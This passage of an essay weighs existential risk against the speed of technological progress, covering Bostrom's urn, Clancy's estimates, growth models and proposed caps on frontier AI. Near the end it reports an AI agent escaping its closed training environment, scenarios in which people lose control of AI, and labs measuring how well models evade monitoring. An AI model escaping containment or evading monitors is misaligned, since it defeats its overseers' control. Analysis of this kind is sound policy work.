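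One of Deutsch's two answers is that creative, optimistic societies will invent protective technologies faster than static ones can invent destructive ones. This may be true of rival states, but an attacker can live in a creative society and use its inventions. The members of Aum Shinrikyo who attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 lived in a rich, open country and used a nerve gas that German chemists had discovered decades earlier.

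His other answer is that people couldn't end civilization today even if they tried. He told Patel that if they used every weapon they have, they would cause vast suffering, but there would be survivors, who would resolve never to do it again. This is a reasonable argument that a war wouldn't cause extinction, but a much weaker argument that it wouldn't pass Bostrom's lower threshold, which it could do while leaving billions alive. He also assumes that the survivors could rebuild, which Cowen doubts.

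Even so, Cowen doesn't want invention to stop. He sees progress as a gamble he would still take, and thinks it is too late to turn back anyway. He supports economic growth, science and a program to protect the Earth from asteroids.

### A toy model of the urn

A toy model makes the dispute more exact. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real numbers. Suppose that the first draw has a chance *p* of being a black ball, and that each safe discovery cuts the risk of every later draw by a fraction *q*. The second draw then has a risk of p(1 − q), the third has a risk of p(1 − q)², and so on. If people keep drawing forever, the risks add up to

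p + p(1 − q) + p(1 − q)² + … = p/q

As long as each risk is small, the chance of never drawing a black ball is about

e^(−p/q)

The table shows the results when the first draw has a 1 percent risk.

| Effect of each discovery on later risk | Chance of no black ball in 100 draws | Chance of never drawing one |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 18% | 0% |
| None | 37% | 0% |
| Cuts it by 1% | 53% | 37% |
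| Cuts it by 2% | 65% | 61% |
| Cuts it by 5% | 82% | 82% |

The second row is Bostrom's original urn, from which people are certain to draw a black ball eventually. If Cowen is right that destruction keeps getting cheaper relative to defense, the first row may be closer to the truth. Deutsch's claim that every discovery makes later ones safer fits all of the last three rows, but the odds of survival differ greatly among them. He could be right and civilization could still have worse than even odds. For better than even odds, *q* must be at least 1.44 times *p*.

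In the last row, more than half of the danger comes in the first 14 draws. A civilization that got through the early draws could then be almost safe, which is close to what Deutsch hopes for.

A constant *q* may be too optimistic, because people probably find the easiest protections first. Suppose instead that the second draw is half as risky as the first, the third a third as risky, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so a black ball is certain eventually, but the chance of getting through a million draws is still 87 percent. Some danger might also be impossible to remove. If the risk never fell below 0.01 percent per draw, the chance of surviving 7,000 draws at that level would be about 50 percent. Survival therefore depends on how quickly knowledge reduces danger and whether that reduction ever stops.

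The model can't show whether people should stop inventing, because it leaves out natural disasters and existing weapons. A civilization that stopped inventing would therefore be perfectly safe in the model.

### Smallpox and the knowledge of how to make it

Vaccines are probably the best evidence for Deutsch's view. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Vaccination wiped it out, and the last natural case was in 1977. The last person to die of the disease, Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 at a British medical school where researchers were studying the virus. If we count only deaths so far, knowledge of smallpox has removed far more danger than it has added.

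But the same success has made a future release more dangerous. Most countries had stopped routine vaccination by the early 1980s, so most people alive today have no immunity. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order pieces of DNA for about $100,000. They wanted a safer vaccine, but their work also suggested that somebody could recreate smallpox. Governments have kept stocks of smallpox vaccine, so the world is better prepared than it would be for an unfamiliar virus.

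In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy cites a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which argues that biological weapons have been hard to make mainly because the research is difficult, whereas the main obstacle for nuclear terrorists was getting the material. If so, anything that makes biology easier for vaccine developers also weakens the main barrier to biological attacks. Attackers can also use a recipe as soon as they have it, but a vaccine protects people only after companies have tested it, made billions of doses and delivered them.

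### The power to aim asteroids

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that knowing how to deflect asteroids also creates a risk, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one toward it. They feared that building a deflection system too early could create a bigger danger than the asteroids themselves.

To make an asteroid miss Earth, people need to shift its path by at most about one Earth radius. About 100 times as many asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's center as hit it, if we ignore gravity. A system that could shift an asteroid by nine Earth radii could therefore cause many more impacts than it could prevent.

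The natural danger is also very small. Astronomers' searches have already cut the yearly chance of a surprise impact by a kilometer-sized asteroid to 1 in 800,000 or less. A deflection system that removed all of that risk would still do more harm than good if the yearly chance of somebody using it to aim such an asteroid at the Earth were higher than 1 in 800,000.

Misuse of asteroid deflection seems unlikely. An attacker would need a space program and years of preparation, other countries might notice and push the asteroid back, and a government that wants to destroy a city already has missiles. But nobody can show that the chance of misuse is below one in a million a year. A safer policy is to build telescopes first, since they can find an asteroid but can't move it, and to keep any powerful deflection system at the design stage until astronomers find an asteroid that it needs to deflect.

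### Clancy's estimate of the returns to science

For biology, Clancy has tried to quantify the benefits and dangers of new knowledge by asking what would happen if the world paused science for a year. Later generations would be slightly poorer and live slightly shorter lives. But the pause would delay by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to engineer deadly viruses. In his main model, that period begins in about 15 years.

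He first considers a simple case in which a parent wants the lives of one child and one grandchild to go well, and each life has the same value, *U*. The child is born just as the time of perils is due to begin. An extra year of science brings an extra year of danger, in which the child has a chance *d* of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild will never exist, so the expected loss is 2*dU*.

The benefit goes to the grandchild. A year of science raises incomes by about 0.25 percent, which Clancy values at 0.125 percent of a lifetime's well-being. It also makes people live about 0.26 percent longer. The costs and benefits are equal when

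2d = 0.125% + 0.26%

or when *d* is about 0.19 percent a year. His full models include everyone alive and the generations after them, and they give a similar break-even point of 0.13 to 0.15 percent.

Clancy then compares this with the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. He calculates that the superforecasters' answers imply engineered pandemics would add about 0.002 percentage points to the yearly death rate, and the specialists' about 0.04. Both are well below the break-even point. In the model he prefers, if there is no new danger, a dollar spent on science does about 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With the specialists' forecasts, it still does 48 times as much.

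The risk of extinction can change the result. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 during the time of perils, and the specialists' answers imply about 1 in 4,375. Clancy calculates how valuable the long-run future would have to be for a pause to be the better choice, measuring its value in years of the present well-being of everyone on Earth. The threshold is between 19,000 and 91,000 years with the superforecasters' risk, depending on how he models health, and between 95 and 470 years with the specialists' risk. So someone who expects civilization to flourish for another thousand years should favor faster science if the superforecasters are right and a pause if the specialists are.

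Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being closer to the truth. He also thinks a pause may come too late to help, because biologists may already have made the dangerous discoveries. Faster science may also bring protection sooner, in his view. Combining these judgments, he estimates about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

He doesn't multiply that 6 percent by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. But by a rough calculation from his preferred model, a 6 percent chance is enough to favor a pause if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present well-being. The calculation leaves out cases in which faster science reduces the risk of extinction, and those could cancel the effect. His estimates are good evidence that science is worth its ordinary risks, but they don't show whether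 it is worth the risk of extinction.

Clancy also estimates something close to *q* in the toy model. His time of perils has about a 2 percent chance of ending each year, for instance because advanced AI transforms the world, so it lasts about 50 years on average. Starting it a year early adds about a fiftieth to the total danger. To offset this, the extra year of science would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2 percent. He estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary death rates by only about 0.26 percent. If research into engineered viruses were no more effective than that, it would achieve only about an eighth of the reduction needed.

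Protective research might well become more effective after an engineered pandemic, because scientists respond strongly to emergencies. After May 2020, about 5 percent of new scientific papers were related to Covid-19, and researchers started more clinical trials than the scale of the disease would have predicted. The tournament's biosecurity specialists also expected protection to improve. Their answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity is 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050, but only 0.13 percent in the second half of the century. These figures are rough because there were only 14 specialists. If faster science makes the danger fall sooner as well as rise sooner, it needn't increase the total danger. But the first engineered pandemic would have to be mild enough for researchers to learn from it.

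### Is invention really random?

Ćirković rejects an assumption behind much of this argument, that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be dangerous. He therefore wants researchers to map possible technologies before anyone invents them. He compares the task to car repair. Fixing his own car looks hopeless to him because it has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic finds it easy, without knowing every part in detail, because he has a rough mental map of how they work together. Ćirković thinks experts could learn to spot black balls in a similar way and leave them in the urn.

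Ćirković considers the objection that technology is too complicated to map, and that if nobody has predicted an invention, it probably has only weak links to what people already know. He replies that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. But this reply also counts against Ćirković, because if experts are so bad at predicting technology, there is less reason to trust their maps.

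Nielsen has a more worrying reason for thinking that invention isn't random. He argues that someone who understands the science can look directly for dangerous arrangements of matter, while billions of years of chance events have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. He therefore rejects the argument that if there were a simple way to destroy the world, nature would have stumbled on it by now. Sometimes just knowing that a simple method exists is enough for someone to find one. The bomb designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb, but refused to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design.

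Bostrom acknowledges some of these problems. He admits that favoring safer inventions makes no sense in his original urn, because nobody can predict the color of any ball. He therefore suggests several changes. The balls could have textures that give some clue to their color. Elastic bands could join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. The urn could be long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others. Many people would also be reaching into it at once, hoping for wealth and fame.

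Bostrom's revised urn metaphor is much better than the original. In the revised version, people can sometimes tell what a ball is before drawing it. Biologists, for example, recognized mirror bacteria as a likely black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, long before anyone could make them. Some balls are also linked, so that drawing one makes another easier to draw, as with vaccine research and pathogen engineering. And because many people are drawing from the urn, one careful scientist can't keep a ball in it by leaving it alone. Ćirković's criticism applies mainly to the original version, although Bostrom does little with the new one after describing it.

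### Choosing what to discover first

If people can sometimes predict what a line of research will produce, they can choose the order in which they invent things. This is the idea behind differential technological development, which Bostrom first proposed in 2002. It could help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, because a defense is much more useful if it arrives before the weapon it protects against. Bostrom suggests putting more effort into air filters, monitoring for disease outbreaks and ways to detect secret weapons programs. He also suggests thinking carefully before improving machines that make DNA.

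The toy model shows how much the order of discoveries could matter. With *p* and *q* both at 1 percent, the chance of never drawing a black ball is 37 percent. Suppose people can recognize 100 safe discoveries that each cut later risk by 1 percent. If they make these first, the first risky draw has a 0.37 percent chance of being black instead of 1 percent, and the chance of never drawing a black ball rises to 69 percent.

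In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought secrecy about military science worked for perhaps five years, and that any attempt to divide technology into useful and harmful subjects would probably fail within ten. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if powerful new defenses are on the way. Bostrom thinks a single month could matter if a dangerous technology adds risk every month until people have a defense against it.

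Somebody also has to pay for the defenses. Air filters that stop an epidemic also protect people who didn't buy them, so companies can't charge for all the good the filters do and will make too few. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies that put others in danger, much as a carbon tax charges polluters.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how delaying AI development can also add danger. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also keeps the world at each level for longer, so state risk builds up. It changes transition risk only through what people learn in the meantime. Putting safety research first is therefore most useful when the danger comes from taking the next step and the research is making progress.

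The answer also depends on whether people can learn about a danger without creating it. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn partly by developing a technology and partly by waiting. Developing it is risky because they can't undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. Going slowly now lets them stop later if they find that going further is too dangerous.

Deutsch accepts that safety improvements may need to come before dangerous research. He told Patel that making laboratories safer before gain-of-function research goes ahead is part of the same experiment, like improving a laboratory's plastic hoses before running dangerous chemicals through them. He called deciding which knowledge people need first a scheduling problem and a difficult part of any research. When Patel asked whether the work could be forbidden until laboratories met a certain standard, Deutsch said that would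 be reasonable in principle.

Deutsch and Bostrom agree that the order of discoveries matters and that dangerous research may sometimes have to wait, but they disagree about who should decide. Deutsch is very suspicious of making all laboratories stop until they meet a single standard, because he suspects that the pause would be unnecessary and the standard wrong. He points out that the most likely leak is an infected worker walking out the front door, which a rule about equipment might not prevent. Bostrom would reply that when one escape could kill billions, the world can't leave the decision to the least careful laboratory.

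Deutsch and Bostrom also disagree about whether some research should never happen. Deutsch told Patel that he wouldn't want to stop something just because it might lead to new knowledge. He would postpone dangerous work until it was safe, whereas Bostrom wants people to give up a few subjects altogether, such as biological weapons.

The difference matters most if no defense is possible. Deutsch believes that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, but those laws might not allow an affordable defense against every weapon. Postponing the research until a defense exists would then amount to banning it. In his remarks about scheduling, Deutsch assumes that the safety research will eventually succeed. Bostrom doesn't assume this, which is one reason he thinks the world may also need much stronger policing and global governance.

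## Models of growth, stagnation and cumulative risk

People who can't choose which discoveries come first may still have some control over the overall pace of discovery. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* is the main attempt to model how that pace affects the chance of survival. Its best-known result supports Deutsch's view that stagnation is dangerous, but for a different reason. The model leaves out the plagues and supernovas he fears, yet permanent stagnation is still fatal because people keep the dangerous technologies they already have.

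The idea began with a 2019 paper, drafted by Aschenbrenner alone, in which he warned that even a short period of stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, he wrote more bluntly that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The joint version of December 2024 is simpler and more cautious, and the two economists revised it again in December 2025.

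### Risk as the area under a curve

When the hazard rate changes over time, the cumulative risk, *X*, is the area under its curve up to a given date. The chance of surviving to that date is

S = e^(−X)

A hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for 200 years gives an area of 0.2 under the curve, and so an 82 percent chance of survival. A civilization has a chance of lasting forever only if the total area is finite, which requires the hazard rate to keep falling fast enough. If the rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, the total area is about 0.14 and the chance of lasting forever is 87 percent. If it instead falls to half its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, the area grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, though the chance of surviving the first million years is still about 40 percent.

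Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only existential catastrophes that people cause. They put the natural extinction rate below 1 in 870,000 a year and ignore the possibility that technology could lower it. Including this benefit would strengthen their case for growth only slightly, because the human-made risk they assume for today is 870 times higher. "Survival" in their model therefore means that humanity never causes its own extinction, although natural causes eventually will.

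### Why stopping is fatal and speed helps

The simplest version includes only state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A given level may include the ability both to engineer pathogens and to make vaccines, and the rate reflects their net effect. If technology stops advancing for good, the rate stays constant, so the area under the curve grows forever and the chance of survival falls toward zero. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival falls to 50 percent after 693 years and 10 percent after about 2,300.

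Faster progress helps because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Suppose civilization needs 200 years to get through a set of dangerous technologies, faces a 0.1 percent risk in each of those years, and is safe afterward.

| Path | Years of danger | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 200 | 18% |
| Twice the speed | 100 | 9.5% |
| Normal speed, with a 100-year halt midway | 300 | 26% |

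The same reasoning applies when the danger rises before it falls. Suppose the first century carries a risk of 0.05 percent a year and the second 0.2 percent. Doubling the speed cuts the total risk from 22 to 12 percent. But it brings the more dangerous period forward by 50 years, so someone living in year 60 would face an annual risk four times as high as on the slower path and might well blame the faster progress. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that the apparent danger of growth may be partly an illusion of this kind.

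A brief surge doesn't have this benefit if technology then falls back to its old path, because it saves no time. Going backward doesn't help either. If a disaster returned the world to its 1924 state, the yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again. If this cycle repeated enough times, a catastrophe would be almost inevitable.

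In this version, speeding up lowers the total area if that area is finite. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary burst of speed. So someone who cares only about whether humanity survives forever has no reason to slow down.

### The trouble with forever

Like Deutsch's argument, a proof that stagnation ends in catastrophe "in the limit" does not establish when the catastrophe would happen. Any real decision depends on how likely catastrophe is in a given period.

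The 0.1 percent in the 2024 draft matches a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in his review of the economics of climate change. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 over a century, is about 0.001 percent a year, as is the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from nuclear weapons. At that rate, a frozen world would take about 69,000 years to reach even odds of destruction. 0.1 percent looks more reasonable for Bostrom's lower threshold of devastation, but people could recover from that, so the model's all-or-nothing treatment of survival would no longer apply.

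Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues more generally that it is a mistake to value safety work by its effect on cumulative risk instead of the risk in a given period. People today have far more influence over this century than over the ten-thousandth. One argument for the cumulative measure is that a decision about how fast to innovate affects the danger in many later centuries, and counting only the first would make almost any delay look good. A fixed horizon of a few thousand years would avoid both problems, but the result would depend heavily on the numbers used.

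A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* described a case where the time horizon matters a great deal. If risk is low now but progress would bring a very high peak, stagnation might be better than going through that peak. Suppose that the present risk is 0.01 percent a year and that progress would bring 50 years at 2 percent, followed by complete safety. Going through the peak carries a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, and a stagnant world would take 10,000 years to accumulate the same risk. But if people stop for 1,000 years and then resume progress, they face the full risk of the peak in addition to the risk from the years of waiting. A temporary halt makes them safer only if they use the time to lower the peak.

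### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing in the simplest version explains why the danger should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption people should give up for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. Let *A* be the level of technology, which determines how much people could consume, and let *x* be the share of this that they actually consume. The hazard rate is proportional to

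A^α × x^β

where α measures how strongly technology raises the danger and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people go on consuming the same share, the danger doubles. If they halve the share instead, they still consume as much as before, and the danger falls by half. This works only because β is larger than α. Otherwise people could become safe only by letting their consumption shrink toward nothing.

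How much the planner gives up depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. A rich person then loses little by consuming 1 percent less, but would still lose everything in a catastrophe.

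The planner gives up consumption until the loss from a further sacrifice equals the gain. The loss from giving up 1 percent of consumption is proportional to C^(1−γ), where *C* is consumption, and the gain is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future. Once the value of the future is close to its ceiling, the hazard rate must fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). If γ is 1.5, the hazard rate halves each time consumption quadruples.

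In this model, civilization has a chance of lasting forever only if γ is above 1, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it is, based on economic research. Poor societies sacrifice nothing for safety, so the danger at first rises as technology advances. Once societies are rich enough to want more protection, the danger falls. The economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

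Their simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible, and assumes growth of 2 percent a year. In the model, the danger peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving forever, starting from today, is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a small gain for a decade but a large one if the future is as valuable as many philosophers think.

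Over 90 percent of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year and so takes more than 170 years to halve. A world frozen at today's hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year would take about 430 years to accumulate as much risk as the growing world ever does. But the growing world runs much of its risk early, so its accumulated risk would be higher for about the first 300 years, and the frozen world's would be higher after that. By these figures, a permanent halt would make people more likely to survive the first three centuries but less likely to survive much longer than that.

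Expected growth can make people safer even before it arrives. People who expect their descendants to be better off have more to lose, so they have a reason to accept stricter rules now. In the model, making society richer changes safety policy in much the same way as making it more patient.

### Stagnation that nobody chooses

In the long run, very slow growth is as fatal as no growth. With the values in the simulation, technology that improved by a fixed amount each year would not make people rich fast enough to limit the total risk. This makes the philosopher William MacAskill's fear that growth may slow down even if nobody wants it to more relevant.

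In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill treats technological stagnation as a major threat, and The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* says he finds it terrifying. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* traces his expectation of stagnation to two trends. Scientific and technological innovation gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, and people have fewer children as their countries grow richer. Eventually there may be too few researchers to keep up the pace. Civilization could then be stuck with the means to destroy itself but without the discoveries that would make it safe.

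MacAskill's case is informal, but it addresses the possibility that technology stops growing, whereas the 2024 draft assumes that growth continues. His second trend looks less threatening if machines can do research, since the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of births. The trend would still matter if people decided not to let machines do research.

### Who is the planner?

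The model treats safety as one worldwide decision, but the real world has no single planner. Commenting on an early version, Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected that this assumes away nearly all of the problem. A world that made decisions this way would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, because nobody gains from a nuclear war. Countries build them because they fear being conquered, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. Each country also receives only a fraction of the benefit when it makes the whole world safer.

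One reply is that people neglect existential risk mainly because they care too little about future generations, and the model allows for an impatient planner. Shulman answered that patience could make rivalry worse, since governments that care about the distant future have more reason to fight over who controls it. He seems right that rivalry is a separate problem. A country could become richer and more patient and still build a dangerous weapon because its enemy was building one.

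Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts effort toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Beyond a critical market size, the companies keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also doubt that the Kuznets curve would appear if people fail to coordinate, or if AI systems' values become fixed early.

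Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth, but they write that the failure would have to be severe and long-lasting. This condition is not very demanding, since competition between nuclear powers has already lasted most of a century.

### Does the formula describe anything real?

Another objection concerns the hazard formula, which in the early version had danger rise with the production of consumer goods and fall with the production of safety, each according to a fixed exponent. Ben Snodin, who reviewed that version, pointed out that nobody has measured these exponents and that they may not stay fixed. If protective technologies are weak now but become powerful later, anyone relying on present values would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable. The actual danger probably depends on which inventions arrive first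 and how well institutions work, which two exponents can't capture.

The appendix to the 2024 draft partly answers Snodin by deriving more general results that don't rely on one formula, although they still require good policy. Snodin thought some conclusions were robust, including that richer people have good reason to spend more on protecting their future and that a temporary period of high danger can arise from fairly simple assumptions. These conclusions make the Kuznets curve plausible, but they don't establish when the danger will peak or how high it will be.

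Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should keep rising. He considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a safer future but finds it unconvincing, because the dangers of advanced AI and engineered pathogens come from what people have learned to do, not from how much they consume. He also doubts that greater wisdom or cooperation would be enough. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population began to care equally about everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, but he thinks the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

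The 2024 draft makes the danger depend directly on technology, which addresses the point about consumption. It answers the larger doubt by arguing that if the risk never falls, catastrophe is certain and acceleration can't make it more so. This is true, but acceleration could bring the catastrophe much closer. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, civilization lasts 1,000 years on average. If growth soon raises the risk permanently to 1 percent a year, the average is about 100 years. Someone who agrees with Thorstad therefore has a good reason to prefer stagnation, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilization's expected life when long-run survival is impossible.

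### When the danger comes from moving

Bostrom's urn describes a different kind of danger, in which the risk comes from drawing a new ball. To represent this transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The time people need to cover a given stretch of technology is proportional to 1 divided by the speed. The total risk over that stretch is therefore proportional to

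speed^ζ × 1/speed = speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect total risk, so ten risky experiments carry the same risk whether scientists do them in one year or in ten. If ζ is 2, because hurried scientists make more mistakes or inspectors can't keep up, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. If ζ is one half, doubling the speed cuts the total risk by 29 percent.

Stopping avoids the risk altogether, whatever the value of ζ, because nobody does the remaining experiments. Slowing down, by contrast, increases the risk when ζ is below 1.

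The planner can change these results too. With the values in the simulation, and once people are making sacrifices for safety, a short burst of faster development lowers the total risk if ζ is below 5. But this depends on one precaution protecting against many experiments at once, as testing sewage for new viruses does and safety equipment in a single laboratory does not. The two economists say this part of their work is far from thorough.

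Most real decisions involve both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, in a passage of the December 2025 version that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that the safest growth rate may be limited but is always above zero if there is any state risk. To illustrate, in the 200-year example, existing dangers contribute 0.2 to the cumulative risk at normal speed. Suppose that new experiments contribute another 0.05 and that ζ is 2.

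| Speed | From existing dangers | From new experiments | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 0.8 | 0.0125 | 56% |
| Normal | 0.2 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Twice normal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Four times normal | 0.05 | 0.2 | 22% |

The safest speed here is twice normal. But if existing dangers are 100 times smaller, as the estimates for nuclear extinction suggest, the safest speed is a fifth of normal, and the chance of catastrophe is about 2 percent. A civilization that stopped completely would take 2,000 years to accumulate that much risk. The abstract of the 2025 version says that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", but as the second case shows, it may also easily be low.

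### The same values, opposite advice

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies a case where risk comes only from development. Society can use AI to grow much faster, but AI may kill everyone. If γ is 1, Jones finds that people should accept up to a 1 in 3 chance of extinction in return for the extra growth. If γ is 2 or more, the acceptable risk falls to about 2 percent or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming enormously rich. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, points out that the result changes if AI also helps people live longer, because longer lives offset some of the risk of dying.

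A high γ therefore favors caution in Jones's model, but in the other model it makes growth the way to become safer. Both results come from the idea that rich people value their lives highly compared with extra consumption. The advice differs because people in Jones's model can avoid the danger by stopping. In an earlier model that he compared to Russian roulette, people with a γ above 1 develop technology up to a certain level and then stop for good.

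Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that stopping would not be perfectly safe, given existing technologies, but this doesn't show that it is more dangerous than continuing. Jones's approximation is reasonable if existing technologies carry a very low risk of extinction and the next one carries a high risk, but poor if the world is already in serious danger and the next technology would reduce that danger.

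### When only technology speeds up

The 2024 draft also contains an example in which acceleration is fatal. The danger in this example is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that depends on the date. The factor might represent treaties, habits and institutions that improve at their own pace however fast technology advances. It falls to a quarter of its starting value after one century, a ninth after two, a sixteenth after three and so on.

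If the danger starts at 0.1 percent a year and technology grows as the square root of time, the total risk is 0.2 and the chance of surviving forever is 82 percent. If technology grows as time to the power of 1.5, danger grows faster than safety. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 16 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. The two cases differ only in how soon the same technologies arrive compared with the institutions that control them.

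This is the formal case for differential technological development, and it limits what can be concluded from the main result, which applies when everything relevant to safety speeds up together. *AI acceleration* nevertheless ends with the warning that slowing AI may be the biggest risk, and 2PM advises executives that zero growth is never safe when danger already exists. Speeding up AI doesn't automatically speed up diplomacy, legislation or the study of how to control AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

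*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the concepts of state risk and transition risk to the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. It takes its starting figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. In the model, slowing down increases state risk but not transition risk, and safety research reduces both for every later system.

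A 12-month pause at the start of that period adds only about 0.02 to the cumulative risk, because the existing systems that keep running are still fairly weak. If researchers learn enough in that year to cut all later risk by 64 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent. If they learn nothing, it rises to about 76 percent. Gan chose the productivity of the research to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of 40 percent for a regulated path, so his model isn't independent evidence that a pause would work this well. It does show that the benefit of a pause depends heavily on how much researchers learn during it, which nobody has measured.

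## What the two arguments imply for a pause after advanced AI

Proposed pauses range from a few months to a million years. They also differ in what would stop, which matters as much as their length. The natural dangers that worry Deutsch grow only if people give up the research that protects against them.

A halt to all research would prevent new black balls for as long as it held, but people would have no new drugs when the old ones stopped working. A halt to frontier AI alone would stop companies from training systems more capable than today's. Doctors, plant breeders and astronomers could carry on with help from existing AI, but so could anyone engineering a pathogen. A halt to selected fields, such as mirror life, would give up the least research, but it would protect only against dangers already recognized.

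### Limits on how capable AI may become

The most prominent current proposals are about frontier AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. AI labs would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had enough safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, but they also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Their plan could therefore lead to a series of pauses, each lasting until the safeguards were good enough.

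In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were more skeptical about stopping. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. OpenAI's new proposal relies on agreement among the labs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared because caution is expensive. It says it paused work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of its closed training environment.

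Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure the week before, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he doubts the measure is enough. It reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and misses the second, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

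The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, but Anthropic scores their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on how well models predict text would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan fears that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make AI misbehave. He wants labs to also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

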